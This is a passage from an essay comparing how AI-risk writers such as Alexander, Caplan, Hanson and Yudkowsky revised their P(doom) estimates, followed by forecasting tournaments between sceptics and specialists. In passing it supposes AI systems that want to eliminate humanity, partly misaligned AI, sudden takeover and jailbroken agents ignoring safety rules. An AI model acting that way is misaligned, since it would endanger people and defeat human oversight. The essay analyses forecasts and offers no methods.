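In the interview, Smith had said that his estimate would fall if someone showed him that such a virus is very hard to engineer, or that AI agents are very hard to jailbreak, that is, to get them to ignore their safety rules. Many biologists already doubt that AI could design the virus. In September he urged readers not to listen to them, arguing that experts tend to confuse what is hard for people with what is hard for AI. Forecasters had recently underestimated AI in mathematics, which gives his argument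 some support. If he won't accept the biologists' judgement, evidence about jailbreaking seems more likely to bring his figure back down.

### Alexander's lower number

Alexander posted his list of opinions on 11 June 2026, after someone misinterpreted them. His P(doom) was 20 percent, compared with the 33 percent chance of extinction he had given in his reply to Cowen. He didn't mention the earlier figure or explain the difference. He said he had been giving the 20 percent figure since before he thought a pause was realistic.

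His list includes some reasons for optimism. Language models seem surprisingly friendly and appear to have learned what human values are, so developers can try to train them to act on those values. These may be why his estimate fell, but he doesn't say so. He also thinks companies' safety work makes a large difference. If they did only as much as ordinary business incentives encourage, he would raise his estimate of the chance that the first unstoppable AI systems want to eliminate humanity from 20 percent to 50 percent.

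That 20 percent leaves out several bad futures. If those systems don't want to eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a further 30 percent chance that human potential is permanently curtailed. An AI might be partly misaligned, or loyal to an abhorrent regime, or there might be a nuclear war or an engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. The total is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

His estimate of existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is therefore about 44 percent. A reader who compares his 20 percent with someone else's P(doom) could easily miss more than half of the risk he is worried about.

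Alexander gave a 40 percent chance that America and China will agree on a well-designed pause in time. He noted that this might seem to lower his P(doom) from 20 to 12 percent, but he left it at 20, arguing that a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer and that it would mostly postpone the danger. He admitted that he might also be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

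He moved towards the pessimists on policy. In April 2023 he feared that the public would ban AI forever. Three years later he was "nervously but committedly" supporting activism for a pause, because he thought the issue had become prominent enough that more activism would do good on balance.

He still thought a 30-year pause would be risky, guessing that it carried a 5 percent chance of destruction by biological weapons, 5 percent by nuclear weapons and 5 percent by social decline. That total of about 15 percent is close to his earlier estimate. In 2023 he had put the chance of death or serious decline without AI at over 50 percent within a century, which at a constant rate is about 19 percent over 30 years. He had lowered his estimate of the danger from AI but become keener on a pause, apparently because he now thought one was achievable.

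### Caplan, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz

Caplan changed his view of AI's abilities because of GPT-4's marks on his exams. His bet with Barnett gave him a reason to do the grading, but he credited the model's performance for the change. He admitted that reasoning from base rates had failed him. He had used much the same reasoning to dismiss hostile AI in 2017, yet he still took another bet on the world's survival in 2026. One bad forecast about exams is weak evidence that the world will end, but it is a reason to trust reasoning from base rates less.

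Hanson's two estimates, made 16 years apart, are nearly identical, though both cover only a sudden takeover by one system. His later writing about AI descendants is mostly about values and may not reflect a change in his estimate.

In 2008 Yudkowsky was already convinced that a fast takeoff would go badly by default, and he wanted researchers to work out how to build a safe AI before somebody built a dangerous one. By 2023 he wanted governments to stop everyone from trying. In between, he conceded that deep learning had advanced faster than he had suggested to Hanson, but he didn't credit Hanson with changing his mind about the danger.

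Mowshowitz's position has changed less. By late 2026 he thought the danger might be closer, based on METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic.

### When sceptics and worriers argue for months

Blog exchanges are a poor test of whether argument can change minds, because the writers choose what to answer and have an audience to impress. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a better test in 2022, a tournament with 169 participants. About half were specialists in particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions. Participants made forecasts, explained them and earned rewards for persuading one another.

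After months of discussion, the specialists and superforecasters had barely converged. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist estimated a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.38 percent.

Alexander reviewed the tournament on Astral Codex Ten, where one reader commented that it was reasonable not to defer to specialists who have no real expertise at prediction in a field where prediction is hard. Another reader had found the tournament through Alexander's blog and taken part in it. If other participants found it the same way, some had probably already read the main arguments and were unlikely to be surprised by them.

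The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and published the results in 2024. It asked them to look for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved far towards the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close the gap by about one percentage point, or 5 percent of it. If each question closed 5 percent of the remaining gap, it would take about 14 to halve the disagreement.

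The groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm and whether that harm would amount to an existential catastrophe. Hanson and Shapira had run into the same difficulty when comparing their estimates.
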